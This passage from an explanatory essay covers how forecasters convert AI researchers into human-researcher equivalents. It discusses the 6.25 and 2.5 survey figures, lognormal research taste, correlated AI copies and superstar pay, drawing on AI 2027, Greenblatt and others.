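Greenblatt's levels show how much an estimate can depend on which engineer is the yardstick. He guesses that an AI that speeds up AI research labor by a factor of 3 would generally feel as smart as an engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, and that one that speeds it up by a factor of 10 would feel like the median engineer at a top AI company. An AI described only as "as good as an engineer" could therefore match either figure. The first AI could speed up research labor that much, despite having only a weak junior engineer's intelligence, because it would also be very fast, persistent and knowledgeable.

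The best engineer and the best researcher may also be different people. Kokotajlo and Lifland require the same speed and number of copies from a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher, but expect the coder to speed up algorithmic progress 5 times and the researcher 25 times. They put a 15 percent chance on the first superhuman coder already being a superhuman researcher or very close to one, because great engineers and great scientists might differ mainly in what they know and share the same general skill at making plans and noticing when they are stuck. If it isn't, they estimate that humans working without AI help would need about 4 years to get from the coder to the researcher, with an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 10 years. One reason is that it is much harder to check whether research contributes to its field than whether code passes its tests, which a program can do.

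### A brilliant coder with a beginner's judgment

Imagine an AI that codes better than any human, very quickly and cheaply, but picks research projects like a first-year student.

| Milestone | Comparison | Does this AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Well-defined tasks, some of which take a skilled researcher a few days | Yes, since a human directs it |
| Anthropic's former threshold | Entry-level research work | Probably, if entry-level staff don't choose their own projects |
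| Superhuman coder | The company's top coder | Yes |
| Automated coder | The entire coding staff | Yes |
| Anthropic's current threshold | The entire research staff, or a doubling of progress | Not by substitution, but possibly by acceleration |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher | No |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Alignment MVP | Top experts at all the cognitive tasks of alignment research | No |

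Real models have shown a milder form of this combination. In the June evaluation of Mythos 5, METR found that the model solved some software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

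A company that ran 1,000 copies of the imaginary AI would have 1,000 workers who code better than its best engineer but have a first-year student's idea of what is worth studying. Their coding skill is the better guide to what the company will get if experienced researchers choose the projects. If the AI chooses the projects, its research judgment is the better guide, and the company may get many well-written programs that answer unimportant questions.

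## How much more a top researcher contributes than a median one

If an AI matches the best researcher at a company, we can state its output in median researchers only if we know how many median researchers, or what multiple of a median researcher's speed, would equal one top researcher. Forecasters have used figures of 2.5, 3.7 and 6.25. All three come largely from the opinions of a few people who know AI companies, and they differ mostly because they are answers to different questions.

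### Eight answers about two companies

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster a company's research would go if everyone there were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers.

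Survey respondents also estimated that if the two companies differed only in experiment selection, which again includes interpreting the results, the all-best company would make 3.25 times as much progress as the all-median one. If the gains multiply, everything else (mainly engineering) accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9. The respondents apparently thought that the best researchers differ from median ones more in experiment selection than in engineering.

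Eight friends are a very small, non-random sample. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so the decimals in 6.25 don't indicate precision. The respondents also had to imagine a company made up entirely of its best people, because nobody has worked at one. Kokotajlo and Lifland find a large gap plausible for other reasons, including their conversations with researchers and the differences in pay.

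The median researcher in the question is the median at the company rather than in the whole field. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the research taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. If so, and counting taste alone, a company's best researcher would be worth between 10 and 33 of the field's median researchers.

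### Why 6.25 became 2.5

For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to estimate how much a company would gain by replacing its actual staff with workers who all match its best person. Actual staff are a mix of abilities, so this gain has to be smaller than the gain from replacing an all-median staff. They assumed that it covers half the distance from an all-median staff to an all-best one.

The halving applies to the logarithm, because these gains multiply. Two equal steps that multiply to 6.25 are each √6.25, or 2.5:

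> all-median company × 2.5 = actual company

> actual company × 2.5 = all-best company

They give the second step a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 5. The 2.5 is therefore not an exchange rate for median researchers.

The first step also relies on the strong assumption that a real company already makes 2.5 times as much progress as it would with median people in every job. A few excellent researchers could have that much effect if they chose projects for everybody else, but not if each person's contribution simply added to the total, as the next model shows.

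### A bell curve for research taste

The later forecasting model from AI Futures, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), uses a full distribution of research taste among humans. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) on that curve therefore multiplies taste by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

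The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly the best in a thousand, at 3.7. That percentile lies 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so

> factor per standard deviation = 3.7^(1/3.09) ≈ 1.53

A researcher one standard deviation above the median is better than about 84 percent of colleagues and has a taste of 1.5. At two standard deviations above the median, taste is 2.3.

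Lifland explained on Filan's podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that a researcher with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same computing power spent on experiments. A taste of 3.7 therefore means that the company learns as much from the experiments this person picks as from 3.7 times as many picked by the median researcher. Taste covers only choosing and interpreting experiments, so the closest survey figure is 3.25, not 6.25.

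The ratio of top to median also depends on the size of the group. With the same factor of 1.53, the best of 100 researchers has a taste of about 2.7, and the best of 10,000 about 4.8. A small alignment team would therefore have a lower ratio than a large company, even if its members varied just as much.

To find the gain from raising everybody to the top, one needs the average taste, which is higher than the median because the best researchers are further above 1 than the worst are below it. For a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,

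> average = e^(s²/2), where s is the natural logarithm of the factor per standard deviation

Here s is 0.42 and the average is 1.09. Raising everyone to 3.7 therefore multiplies the company's taste by 3.7 ÷ 1.09, or about 3.4.

The square-root rule, applied to 3.7, would give a much lower gain of 1.9. A lognormal distribution with its 99.9th percentile at 6.25 gives a higher one. Its average is 1.19, so raising everyone to the top would give a gain of 5.2, about twice the 2.5 in AI 2027. The bottom half of the bell curve explains a little of the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that companies try not to hire people below some cutoff, so the lower half of a real staff is probably more bunched together. But even if nobody were below the median, the average taste would rise only to 1.23, and the gain would still be 3.0. Most of the disagreement is about how much the best people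 already help everyone else.

In a mid-2026 update of the model, Lifland raised his median estimate of the top figure from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo also used 4, and a third forecaster used 4.35.

### Kwa's two doubts

In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Thomas Kwa questioned how the model averages research taste. He thought the top 0.3 percent of researchers probably add more than 0.3 percent × 3.7 to a company's overall taste, because they can set research directions.

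In a company of 1,000, the three people he has in mind would supply 11 of the 1,094 units of taste. If median researchers replaced them, the company would lose less than 1 percent of its taste. It is hard to believe that losing its three best scientists would affect an AI company so little.

Lifland accepted the point. The smallest fix would be to replace the average across people with some other aggregate, which the team had intended to do but hadn't got to. A faithful version would have to track how much computing power each human and each AI has for experiments, which he thought would be pretty complicated. He added that the model ignores ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

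A different rule for combining researchers' taste could change the results considerably. Suppose leaders with a taste of 3.7 determine half the value of a company's experiments, and the average researcher determines the other half. The company's overall taste is then 2.4, and raising everyone to 3.7 improves it only 1.5 times, because the leaders are already at that level. But each leader is worth far more than 3.7 median researchers, because their judgment affects other people's experiments as well as their own. So the same AI could be worth much more to a company with poor leadership than to one where excellent people already choose the projects.

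Kwa also doubted the model's extrapolation. The model measures an AI's taste in human standard deviations and lets it keep rising as the AI improves. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would be three times as far above the median as the top researcher is, so the model implies that its ideas would be about 3.7³, or 50, times as good as the median researcher's. Kwa said he had no idea whether that was true.

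Lifland replied that the model limits taste, so growth eventually slows, and that a constant factor is a good approximation around the human range. For that range he had a survey of 12 people, which let him compare the top researcher with both the median researcher and one at the 90th percentile. If every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, both comparisons should imply the same value for it. For example, if the top researcher's taste is 3.7 times the median, the 90th-percentile researcher's should be 1.7 times the median, making the top researcher about 2.2 times as good as the 90th-percentile one.

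The answers fit a lognormal curve fairly well. Dividing the factor between the 90th percentile and the top by the factor between the median and the top gave a median ratio of 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. A lognormal curve would give exactly 1. Lifland said to take this with "a huge grain of salt", and it concerns only humans. It gives some reason to trust the shape of the curve up to three standard deviations, but no reason to trust it at nine.

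Greenblatt is similarly unsure. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he writes that the best research scientist at a large AI company seems much better than the median one, with no sign of returns flattening near the top, so he wouldn't expect them to flatten immediately above it. But he thinks they might flatten just a little beyond the human range, and that people probably won't have great measurements even within it. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at choosing experiments, though they called this kind of reasoning highly speculative.

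Kwa left research taste out of his own model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He treats early taste as continuous with the planning that coding involves, and ignores later taste. If he is right about early taste, the survey's split between experiment selection and everything else is partly artificial, because planning code well already takes some taste.

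### Davidson's 1.5, corrected to 2.2

At least one expert, Tom Davidson, has already made a mistake over the difference between 2.5 and 6.25. His model of AI-driven progress requires an estimate of how much research speeds up when AI researchers get smarter, rather than more numerous. His parameters implied that a tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) would make research progress 4 times as fast. He checked this against the AI 2027 survey.

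The check needs an estimate of how far a tenfold increase moves an AI through the human range. Greenblatt, judging mainly from how successive models scored on exams and programming contests, had suggested about 1.2 standard deviations, with very wide error bars. Redwood Research also gives his rough figure for the gap between a company's median employee and its best few researchers, which is 3 standard deviations. A tenfold increase would then cover 1.2 ÷ 3, or 40 percent, of the gap:

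> with 2.5 for the whole gap: 2.5^0.4 ≈ 1.4

> with 6.25 for the whole gap: 6.25^0.4 ≈ 2.1

Davidson's spreadsheet first gave 1.5. A reader pointed out that he had used 2.5, the gain from replacing a real, mixed staff with the best researchers. All copies of an AI model improve together, so the right comparison is between a company of all-median researchers and one of all-best researchers. Davidson switched to 6.25, which raised his result to 2.2.

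That is still well below the 4 in his model, and he took it as a sign that he might have given too much weight to smarter AI. The reader was less worried, because plausible errors in the inputs could bring the result up to 4. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Greenblatt assumed that each tenfold increase would also allow three times as many copies and make them 1.25 times as fast. A company that put the whole increase into intelligence would presumably get more than 1.2 standard deviations.

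Davidson suspected that the survey might understate how much more the very best researchers contribute. Perhaps the step from the tenth-best researcher to the best is worth as much as the whole step from the median to the best. In a company of 100, the tenth-best person is at about the 90th percentile, which is the comparison in Lifland's 12-person survey. The answers to that survey imply slightly less gain per standard deviation near the top of such a company, so they don't support the idea, but 12 respondents are too few to rule it out.

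### One hundred AI researchers in three exchange rates

Suppose a company runs 100 AI researchers, each as good as its best human researcher and working at human speed. How many median human researchers are they worth?

One could multiply 100 by the exchange rate. This treats a top researcher as several people. Or one could treat a top researcher as a single person who works several times as fast, which is worth more. With the parallel exponent λ, the number of median researchers is then

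> 100 × (exchange rate)^(1/λ)

| Exchange rate | What it compares | As headcount | As speed, λ = 0.5 | As speed, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | All-best staff with actual staff | 250 | 625 | 990 |
| 3.7 | Top researcher with median, taste only | 370 | 1,370 | 2,600 |
| 6.25 | All-best staff with all-median staff | 625 | 3,900 | 9,800 |

The same 100 AIs count as anywhere from 250 to 9,800 people. The top row is measured in average existing employees rather than median researchers, because its figure of 2.5 compares the AIs with the company's current mix of staff. That figure assumes each existing employee is worth 2.5 median researchers on average, so the 250 in the headcount column become 625 median researchers, which matches the bottom row.

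The speed columns are closer to what the respondents were asked, which was how much faster research would go with better people, not how many more people would have the same effect. Lifland's taste figure also multiplies a company's whole research effort. In a note on the AI Futures model, Kokotajlo observes that a speed multiplier for coding labor is roughly the square root of the headcount multiplier (λ = 0.5). On that basis, 100 top researchers are worth about 3,900 median ones.

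Even this may be too low if the survey is read literally, because Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the 6.25 as a gain in progress with a fixed amount of computing power. Median researchers who only work faster soon run short of computing power for their experiments. Labor has an exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula for the pace of algorithmic progress, so median staff would have to work 28 times as fast to make progress 6.25 times as fast. At λ = 0.5, the 100 AIs would then be worth 78,000 median researchers.

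No company is likely to plan around that number. It is so large because the formula substitutes extra labor for good judgment, while a top researcher partly avoids the shortage of machines by choosing better experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes a related criticism of Davidson and a coauthor, who convert every improvement into extra parallel workers. It describes this as a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. For an AI whose main advantage is judgment, "its experiments are worth 3.7 times as much" is easier to interpret than a number of people.

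### Older studies of programmers and scientists

The most famous measurement of how much programmers differ comes from a 1968 experiment by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant on whether programmers work better with direct access to a computer. Twelve experienced programmers worked on the same problems, and on one problem the slowest took 28 times as long to debug the program as the fastest. Lutz Prechelt reexamined the data in 1999 and noted that this ratio compares people who had different kinds of access. Among those with the same kind, the largest ratio was about 14.

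Both numbers compare the fastest person with the slowest, so one participant getting stuck can make the ratio huge. An exchange rate compares the best with the median instead. The experiment also gave everyone a fixed problem, so it measured implementation but not the choice of what to build, which the AI 2027 respondents thought varied more.

John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch (1990) combined studies of output across many occupations and found that output varies more between workers in complex jobs than in simple ones. In the most complex jobs, the top 1 percent of workers produced about 2.3 times as much as the average worker. In the AI Futures distribution of research taste, the top 1 percent average about 2.9 times the overall average, so this distribution is somewhat wider than the one for complex jobs in general.

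Counts of scientific papers give much larger gaps. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors with n papers is roughly 1/n² of the number with one, and that about 60 percent of authors have only one. The median author therefore has one paper, and someone with 20 papers counts as 20 median authors. Unlike the median at OpenAI, this one includes people who published once and left research.

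In 1957 William Shockley, a physicist who had shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported that publication rates among researchers employed within large laboratories roughly followed a lognormal distribution. He suggested that this was because publishing a paper takes several stages, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognizing a worthwhile result and writing it up, and a weakness at any stage reduces the whole output. Someone who is 50 percent better than a colleague at each of eight stages would publish about 25 times as much. This is probably the best argument for a lognormal curve in research, and it applies to alignment as well as to physics. It supports the shape of the curve, but the 3.7 can't be derived from it, because that figure depends on how many abilities matter and how strongly they are correlated.

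None of these studies measured alignment researchers, and their measures wouldn't suit alignment work well. Debugging time is a useful measure when everyone has the same problem and a program can check the answer. Paper counts treat each paper as equally useful, but an alignment researcher could publish ten convincing papers on a method that fails on more capable models. The AI 2027 survey doesn't isolate alignment research either, since its respondents were judging all research at their companies, and most of that research presumably aimed to make AI more capable.

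In alignment, the gap could be larger than 6.25 for the more philosophical work, where many competent people may make no progress and the median contribution may be close to zero. Dividing by a number that small gives an enormous ratio that is a poor measure of how good the top researcher is. The gap is probably smaller than 6.25 for experiments with a fixed goal and an agreed test, because a good test makes up for some of a median researcher's weaker judgment. A single exchange rate for all of alignment research would have to average over both kinds of work, and nobody has measured the gap in either.

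## Whether many average researchers can replace one excellent one

An exchange rate between top and median researchers is valid only if enough median researchers can do what a top one does. This is true for some work. Four people who each label ten chatbot transcripts an hour can replace one who labels 40. Other work is more like a high jump, where ten people who can each clear 1.5 meters can't together clear two. Research includes tasks of both kinds, so whether quantity can replace quality depends on how people's contributions combine.

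### Best attempts and weakest steps

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' contributions combine into a group result. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applied his scheme to teams of AI agents. Labeling transcripts is an additive task, since every contribution counts toward the total. The best contribution decides the result of a disjunctive task, as long as the group recognizes it, and the worst contribution decides the result of a conjunctive task.

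In alignment research, a team looking for a prompt that makes a model misbehave needs only one that works, and it loses only time and computing power on failed attempts, whereas a safety test needs sound data, code and analysis. A serious mistake in any of these can make the test's result worthless.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed the best-known model of weakest-step production in 1993. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model a product takes several steps, one worker does each step, and a worker's quality q is the share of the product's value that survives that step:

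> expected value = value of a flawless product × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

No q can be above 1, so a product never keeps a larger share of its value than the lowest q among its steps. Suppose six people each handle one stage of a research project, from choosing the question to checking the result. If everyone has a q of 0.95, the project keeps 74 percent of its possible value. If everyone has a q of 0.8, it keeps only 26 percent. Replacing one member of the stronger team with someone whose q is 0.5 cuts the share from 74 percent to 39 percent.

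Kremer assumed that a firm can't make up for a poor worker by putting several on the same step. In research, whether that holds depends on how well someone can check the results. Suppose three people attempt every step, each with an 80 percent chance of getting it right. If someone can always pick out a correct version when there is one, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole project 95 percent, which is better than the stronger team managed. If nobody can tell the versions apart and the team picks one at random, the project's chance of success stays at 26 percent. A majority vote would raise it to 52 percent, but only if the three people make their mistakes independently.

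### How good the best of many attempts is

Quantity does best on tasks where only the best attempt counts. Suppose the quality of attempts by average researchers follows a bell curve. The best of a larger batch is likely to be further above average:

| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

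Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts by average researchers improves the best result less than the previous increase did. If a top researcher's typical attempt is one standard deviation above average, the best of four attempts by average researchers is enough to match it. Matching a lead of two standard deviations takes about 27 attempts, three takes about 440, and four takes about 18,000. An exchange rate that is right for one problem can therefore be far too low for another where the top researcher has a bigger lead.

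The top researcher can also try more than once. If that person has a lead of two standard deviations and makes ten attempts, matching the best of them would take about 3,000 average attempts, or 300 for each of the ten, instead of the 27 needed to match a single attempt. Even these numbers may be too low. A bell curve has no upper limit, so it gives average researchers at least a tiny chance of having any idea, including ideas that might require knowledge or ability they don't have.

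The gain also depends on someone recognizing the best attempt. If r is the correlation between a judge's ratings and true quality, and both follow bell curves, then

> expected quality of the chosen attempt = r × expected best

If the correlation (r) between a judge's ratings and the true quality of the attempts is 0.5, choosing from 10,000 attempts gives a result 1.9 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge could do as well with about 23 attempts. If r is zero, the judge is picking at random, and 10,000 attempts are worth no more than one. AI models' ability to judge research proposals is therefore at least as important as the number of proposals they can write.

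Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much is lost when nobody can recognize a right answer. They ran teams of up to 30 copies of 13 small open models on test questions. On grade-school math problems, a single copy was right 34 percent of the time on average, and there was a 54 percent chance that at least one of 30 copies was right. But when the teams chose their most common answer, going from 2 copies to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Adding votes makes a team more certain to choose the answer the model gives most often, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

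Most of these models had to answer before giving their reasons, which probably made voting look worse than it usually is. In the two models that reasoned first, voting among 30 copies added 7.2 and 2.8 points. The models also had at most 20 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the ones companies would use for research.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also tested something close to replacing one excellent researcher with a group. They had five different models vote, choosing the combination on half the questions and testing it on the other half. The group got 83 percent right, compared with an average of 61 percent for its members and 87 percent for its best member alone. Using only the best member would therefore have been more accurate, provided it could be identified beforehand.

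### Why copies of one model count for less

The table of best attempts assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and training data. Their answers differ because models choose words partly at random, and because copies may have different instructions or see different results. But if the model has a mistaken idea about how deception would show up in a neural network, most copies will probably share it.

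Survey statisticians had a similar problem long before AI. Interviewing 100 people from one street gives less information than interviewing 100 people from across a country, because neighbors resemble each other. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* has the standard correction. If N estimates have the same variance and an average correlation of c, the variance of their mean is (1 + (N − 1)c) ÷ N times the variance of one estimate. For independent estimates it would be 1 ÷ N. The number of independent estimates that would give an equally reliable mean is therefore

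> effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)c)

For 10,000 copies with a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is 10,000 ÷ 100.99, or about 99. As the number of copies grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 100, so a million copies would hardly be better than 10,000. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to panels of AI judges and shows that a larger panel can't add independent evidence without limit if its members' errors remain positively correlated.

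Measured correlations are much higher than 0.01. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, copies of the same model tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.93. By the formula, 30 copies were worth between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. The correlations are this high partly because some questions are easier than others, so they may differ a lot in research.

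Using different models helps somewhat. An earlier paper, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), combined models from three developers and found that the ceiling on the effective number rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions. Discussion can have the opposite effect. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies gave the equivalent of about 6 different answers when each revised its work alone, but only 1.8 when they read each other's answers. Discussion didn't make the teams noticeably more accurate than solo revision did.

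The effective number applies to averages, and it would be a mistake to look up 99 in the table of best attempts. For a search, the corresponding formula (again assuming bell curves) is

> expected best of N correlated attempts = √(1 − c) × expected best of N independent attempts

A correlation of 0.01 between copies lowers the expected best of 10,000 by only half a percent, to about 3.8 standard deviations above average. These copies can therefore be worth almost 10,000 independent workers when searching for an attack that either works or doesn't, but only 99 when estimating how likely a new model is to deceive its users.

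High correlation hurts searches too. At a correlation of 0.64, the expected best of 10,000 falls to 2.3, and the best result varies much more from problem to problem. Nearly all the copies do well if the model's general approach suits the problem. If it doesn't, they all start at a disadvantage, and running more of them won't change the approach.

### How alike AI researchers are in practice

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that more researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things, since two copies of the same paper are no better than one. Copies of today's AI models have highly correlated biases, and he suspects that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins. He expects these biases to become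 less correlated eventually, because developers can modify neural networks much more easily than human brains and could make AI teams more varied than human ones.

The largest test of whether varied ideas help AI research agents covers 11,000 runs. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) gave agents 75 tasks from past machine-learning contests and recorded which kinds of model each agent planned to train in its first few ideas. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. This could be because better AI models have both more varied ideas and better coding skills, so the researchers also ran an experiment on 22 of the tasks. They told some agents to come up with similar ideas, and the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one agent design and 8.4 with another.

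About half of this drop came from two contests, both on rewriting text in a standard form. The agents with less variety kept trying to train the same model, failed to get it working and ran out of time. The more varied agents sometimes failed with that model too, but they had also tried other things. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having a fallback when the code didn't work, which better coders would need less. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that as agents get better at coding, variety will matter more for exploring possible solutions, which their experiment couldn't test well.

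A comparison with human researchers shows how similar AI runs can be. In an earlier project, 164 human teams used the same record of 720 million trades to test six hypotheses about a European futures market, such as whether it had become more efficient. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the same instructions to an agent built on GPT-5.2 and ran it 158 times. The agent wrote code without seeing the confidential data, and the researchers ran the code on their own machines.

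Huang and colleagues published the detailed choices for two of the hypotheses. For both, all 158 runs measured change over time by fitting a straight trend line, which about 36 percent of human teams did. No run removed or adjusted extreme values, although about a third of the human teams did. The middle 80 percent of the AI estimates covered a narrower range than the human ones on five of the six hypotheses. On the sixth, the share of client trades that used a certain type of order, the AI estimates were much more spread out.

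When 158 AI runs all choose the trend line, they provide hardly any more evidence that it's the right choice than one run does. Running several versions from one company may not add much variety either, since three other OpenAI models made similar choices. The AI runs may still be right. Huang and colleagues define an AI "error" as a departure from what human teams did, and they note that the AI avoided a method some human teams used that produces badly biased estimates.

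Other experiments have found more disagreement. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, tested six hypotheses about trading in a large American fund and didn't all reach the same answer. Most of the disagreement came from a few choices of method, and agents that made the same choices got similar results. So 150 agents divided between three methods provide closer to three opinions than 150 on which method is right.

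*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) is more encouraging. In a social science study that many human analysts had already done, AI agents often tried many more versions of the analysis than the humans, and their estimates mostly stayed close to the range of human conclusions. How alike AI researchers are seems to depend on the task and on how people set them up, so a correlation measured in one setting may be badly wrong in another.

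### Superstar pay

Large differences in pay suggest that companies may not be able to replace an excellent researcher with several average ones. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough annual pay figures of $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, $1 million for most researchers at leading companies and over $30 million for a few stars.

Epoch AI argues that small differences in quality can lead to huge differences in pay, so the stars need not be 30 times as good as their colleagues. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It happens when one person's work can reach a very large market and quantity doesn't easily make up for quality. AI research appears to meet both conditions. One improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so even a slightly better improvement can be worth a lot of money. And companies have limited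 computing power for experiments, so they can't just hire more people and let everyone try everything.

In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. The star is only 1.5 times as productive, but hiring more very good researchers doesn't help because they all get the same two insights. The example depends on that overlap. If two very good researchers learned from different experiments, they would have four insights between them, one more than the star.

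Epoch AI also mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty that treats research as picking apples. Researchers search independently and find new ideas at a rate proportional to how many remain. If one researcher would find 10 percent of the ideas that people of that ability can find, ten would find 65 percent, and fifty would find more than 99 percent. A fifty-first would add almost nothing, but a better researcher might find ideas that the others can't.

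Pay may also differ from research value for other reasons:

- Companies in a race may pay almost anything for a slightly better chance of winning, even if society gains little from who wins.
- Star researchers know the results of expensive experiments that a rival hasn't run.
- Many of them manage teams, so their pay reflects more than their own research.
- Companies might simply be wrong about how much quality matters.

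This is a problem for measures that use pay to count researchers. If $300,000 buys one effective researcher, as in the earlier wage example, someone who earns $30 million counts as 100 researchers, even though that person may be only twice as good as a colleague. The same point also weakens one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasons for believing there is a large gap between top and median researchers. High pay is better evidence that companies can't easily replace their best people with a larger number of average ones, although the companies may be paying partly for secrets and management.

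### Mediocre researchers and geniuses

Estimates of how many AI researchers a company could run usually ignore whether many average researchers can replace one excellent one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They assume that a day of research takes an AI about 500,000 tokens, based on what models produced in tests lasting up to eight hours. That gives 20 million AI researchers, an estimate that could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes AI that is as good as top experts and costs no more to run than today's models.

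In their supplementary materials, Chan and colleagues add, without giving evidence, that "even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers" may not be able to replace one genius. Their model of accelerating progress assumes that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to improvements in AI's abilities. If no number of mediocre researchers equals a genius, then going from mediocre to brilliant AI adds more than the model assumes, and progress could speed up more than they estimate. It would also mean that, until AI is brilliant, a large number of AI researchers could be worth much less than their headcount suggests.

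### The slow company

Ryan Greenblatt has an argument for expecting a lot from a large, fast and excellent AI workforce. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
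| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Today's mix | Everyone about as good as today's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers that work 50 times as fast as humans. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match SlowCorp's total progress. He argues that AutomatedCorp should then be ahead of NormalCorp by at least a similar factor, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be severely held back but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why adding research labor would stop helping much at exactly today's level.

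He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. These aliens could make the same argument about a company like NormalCorp, and they would be wrong to assume that faster and better staff wouldn't help. He sees no particular reason to think that humans are in a different position.

The argument changes speed, headcount and quality at once. The first two rows of the table change the amount of work, and only the last changes its quality. Greenblatt assumes that extra people help less in an already large company, so he uses a parallel exponent of 0.7 for going from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for 4,000 to 200,000. Each increase is then worth about the same as making the existing staff three times as fast.

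His formula for the pace of algorithmic progress, which raises labor to the power of 0.55, gives a rough idea of how much each change contributes. Working 50 times as fast multiplies progress by 8.6, and the extra staff multiply it by another 1.9. Together they make progress about 16 times as fast in either comparison, before any change in quality. That exceeds his minimum of 10 and accounts for most of his 20. He published the formula for a different purpose and is unsure of its exponents, but most of the effect in the thought experiment evidently comes from working faster, and the thought experiment doesn't show that a larger number of average people can replace an excellent one.

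Greenblatt acknowledges that the two changes in quality may not be equivalent. SlowCorp loses all its best people, while AutomatedCorp gets many more people as good as NormalCorp's best. If a few leaders choose most of the projects, losing them could hurt more than adding others like them would help. In the earlier example of a company whose leaders determine half the value of its experiments, replacing everyone with median researchers would divide that value by 2.4, but raising everyone to the leaders' level would multiply it by only 1.5.

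He also assumes that AI companies have solved the problem of copies thinking alike. He notes that AI researchers could each be as good as any human and still be worse as a group, because they might all miss the best ideas. If 200,000 copies duplicated each other's work so much that they were worth only 4,000 varied people, AutomatedCorp would lose the factor of 1.9 from its extra staff. It would keep the benefits of speed and individual quality, so the predicted gain would be smaller but still large.

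A closer test of whether quantity can replace quality would be a company with AutomatedCorp's 50 years and 200,000 people, all of them median researchers. AI 2027 estimates that a real staff makes progress 2.5 times as fast as an all-median one. Dividing 16 by 2.5 suggests that this company would still make progress more than six times as fast as NormalCorp. But both the formula and the division assume that enough speed and headcount can make up for any lack of quality. If the next advance needs an idea that no median researcher would think of or recognize, the company could work for all 50 years without making that advance.

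## Research taste and how well models judge proposals

A company that relies on AI researchers for ideas also needs someone who can recognize the good ideas. That skill is part of research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

In the earlier example of a chatbot that agrees with users' mistakes, a well-designed experiment would include questions on which the user is right, to catch a model that contradicts everybody. When interpreting the results, a good researcher would ask whether a small rise in the score would disappear if the team trained the model again.

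*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste (choosing which problem to pursue) and tactical taste (choosing how to pursue it). Strategic taste includes noticing that an odd result deserves investigation. Tactical taste is easier to test because the goal is already fixed.

### How taste differs from other skills

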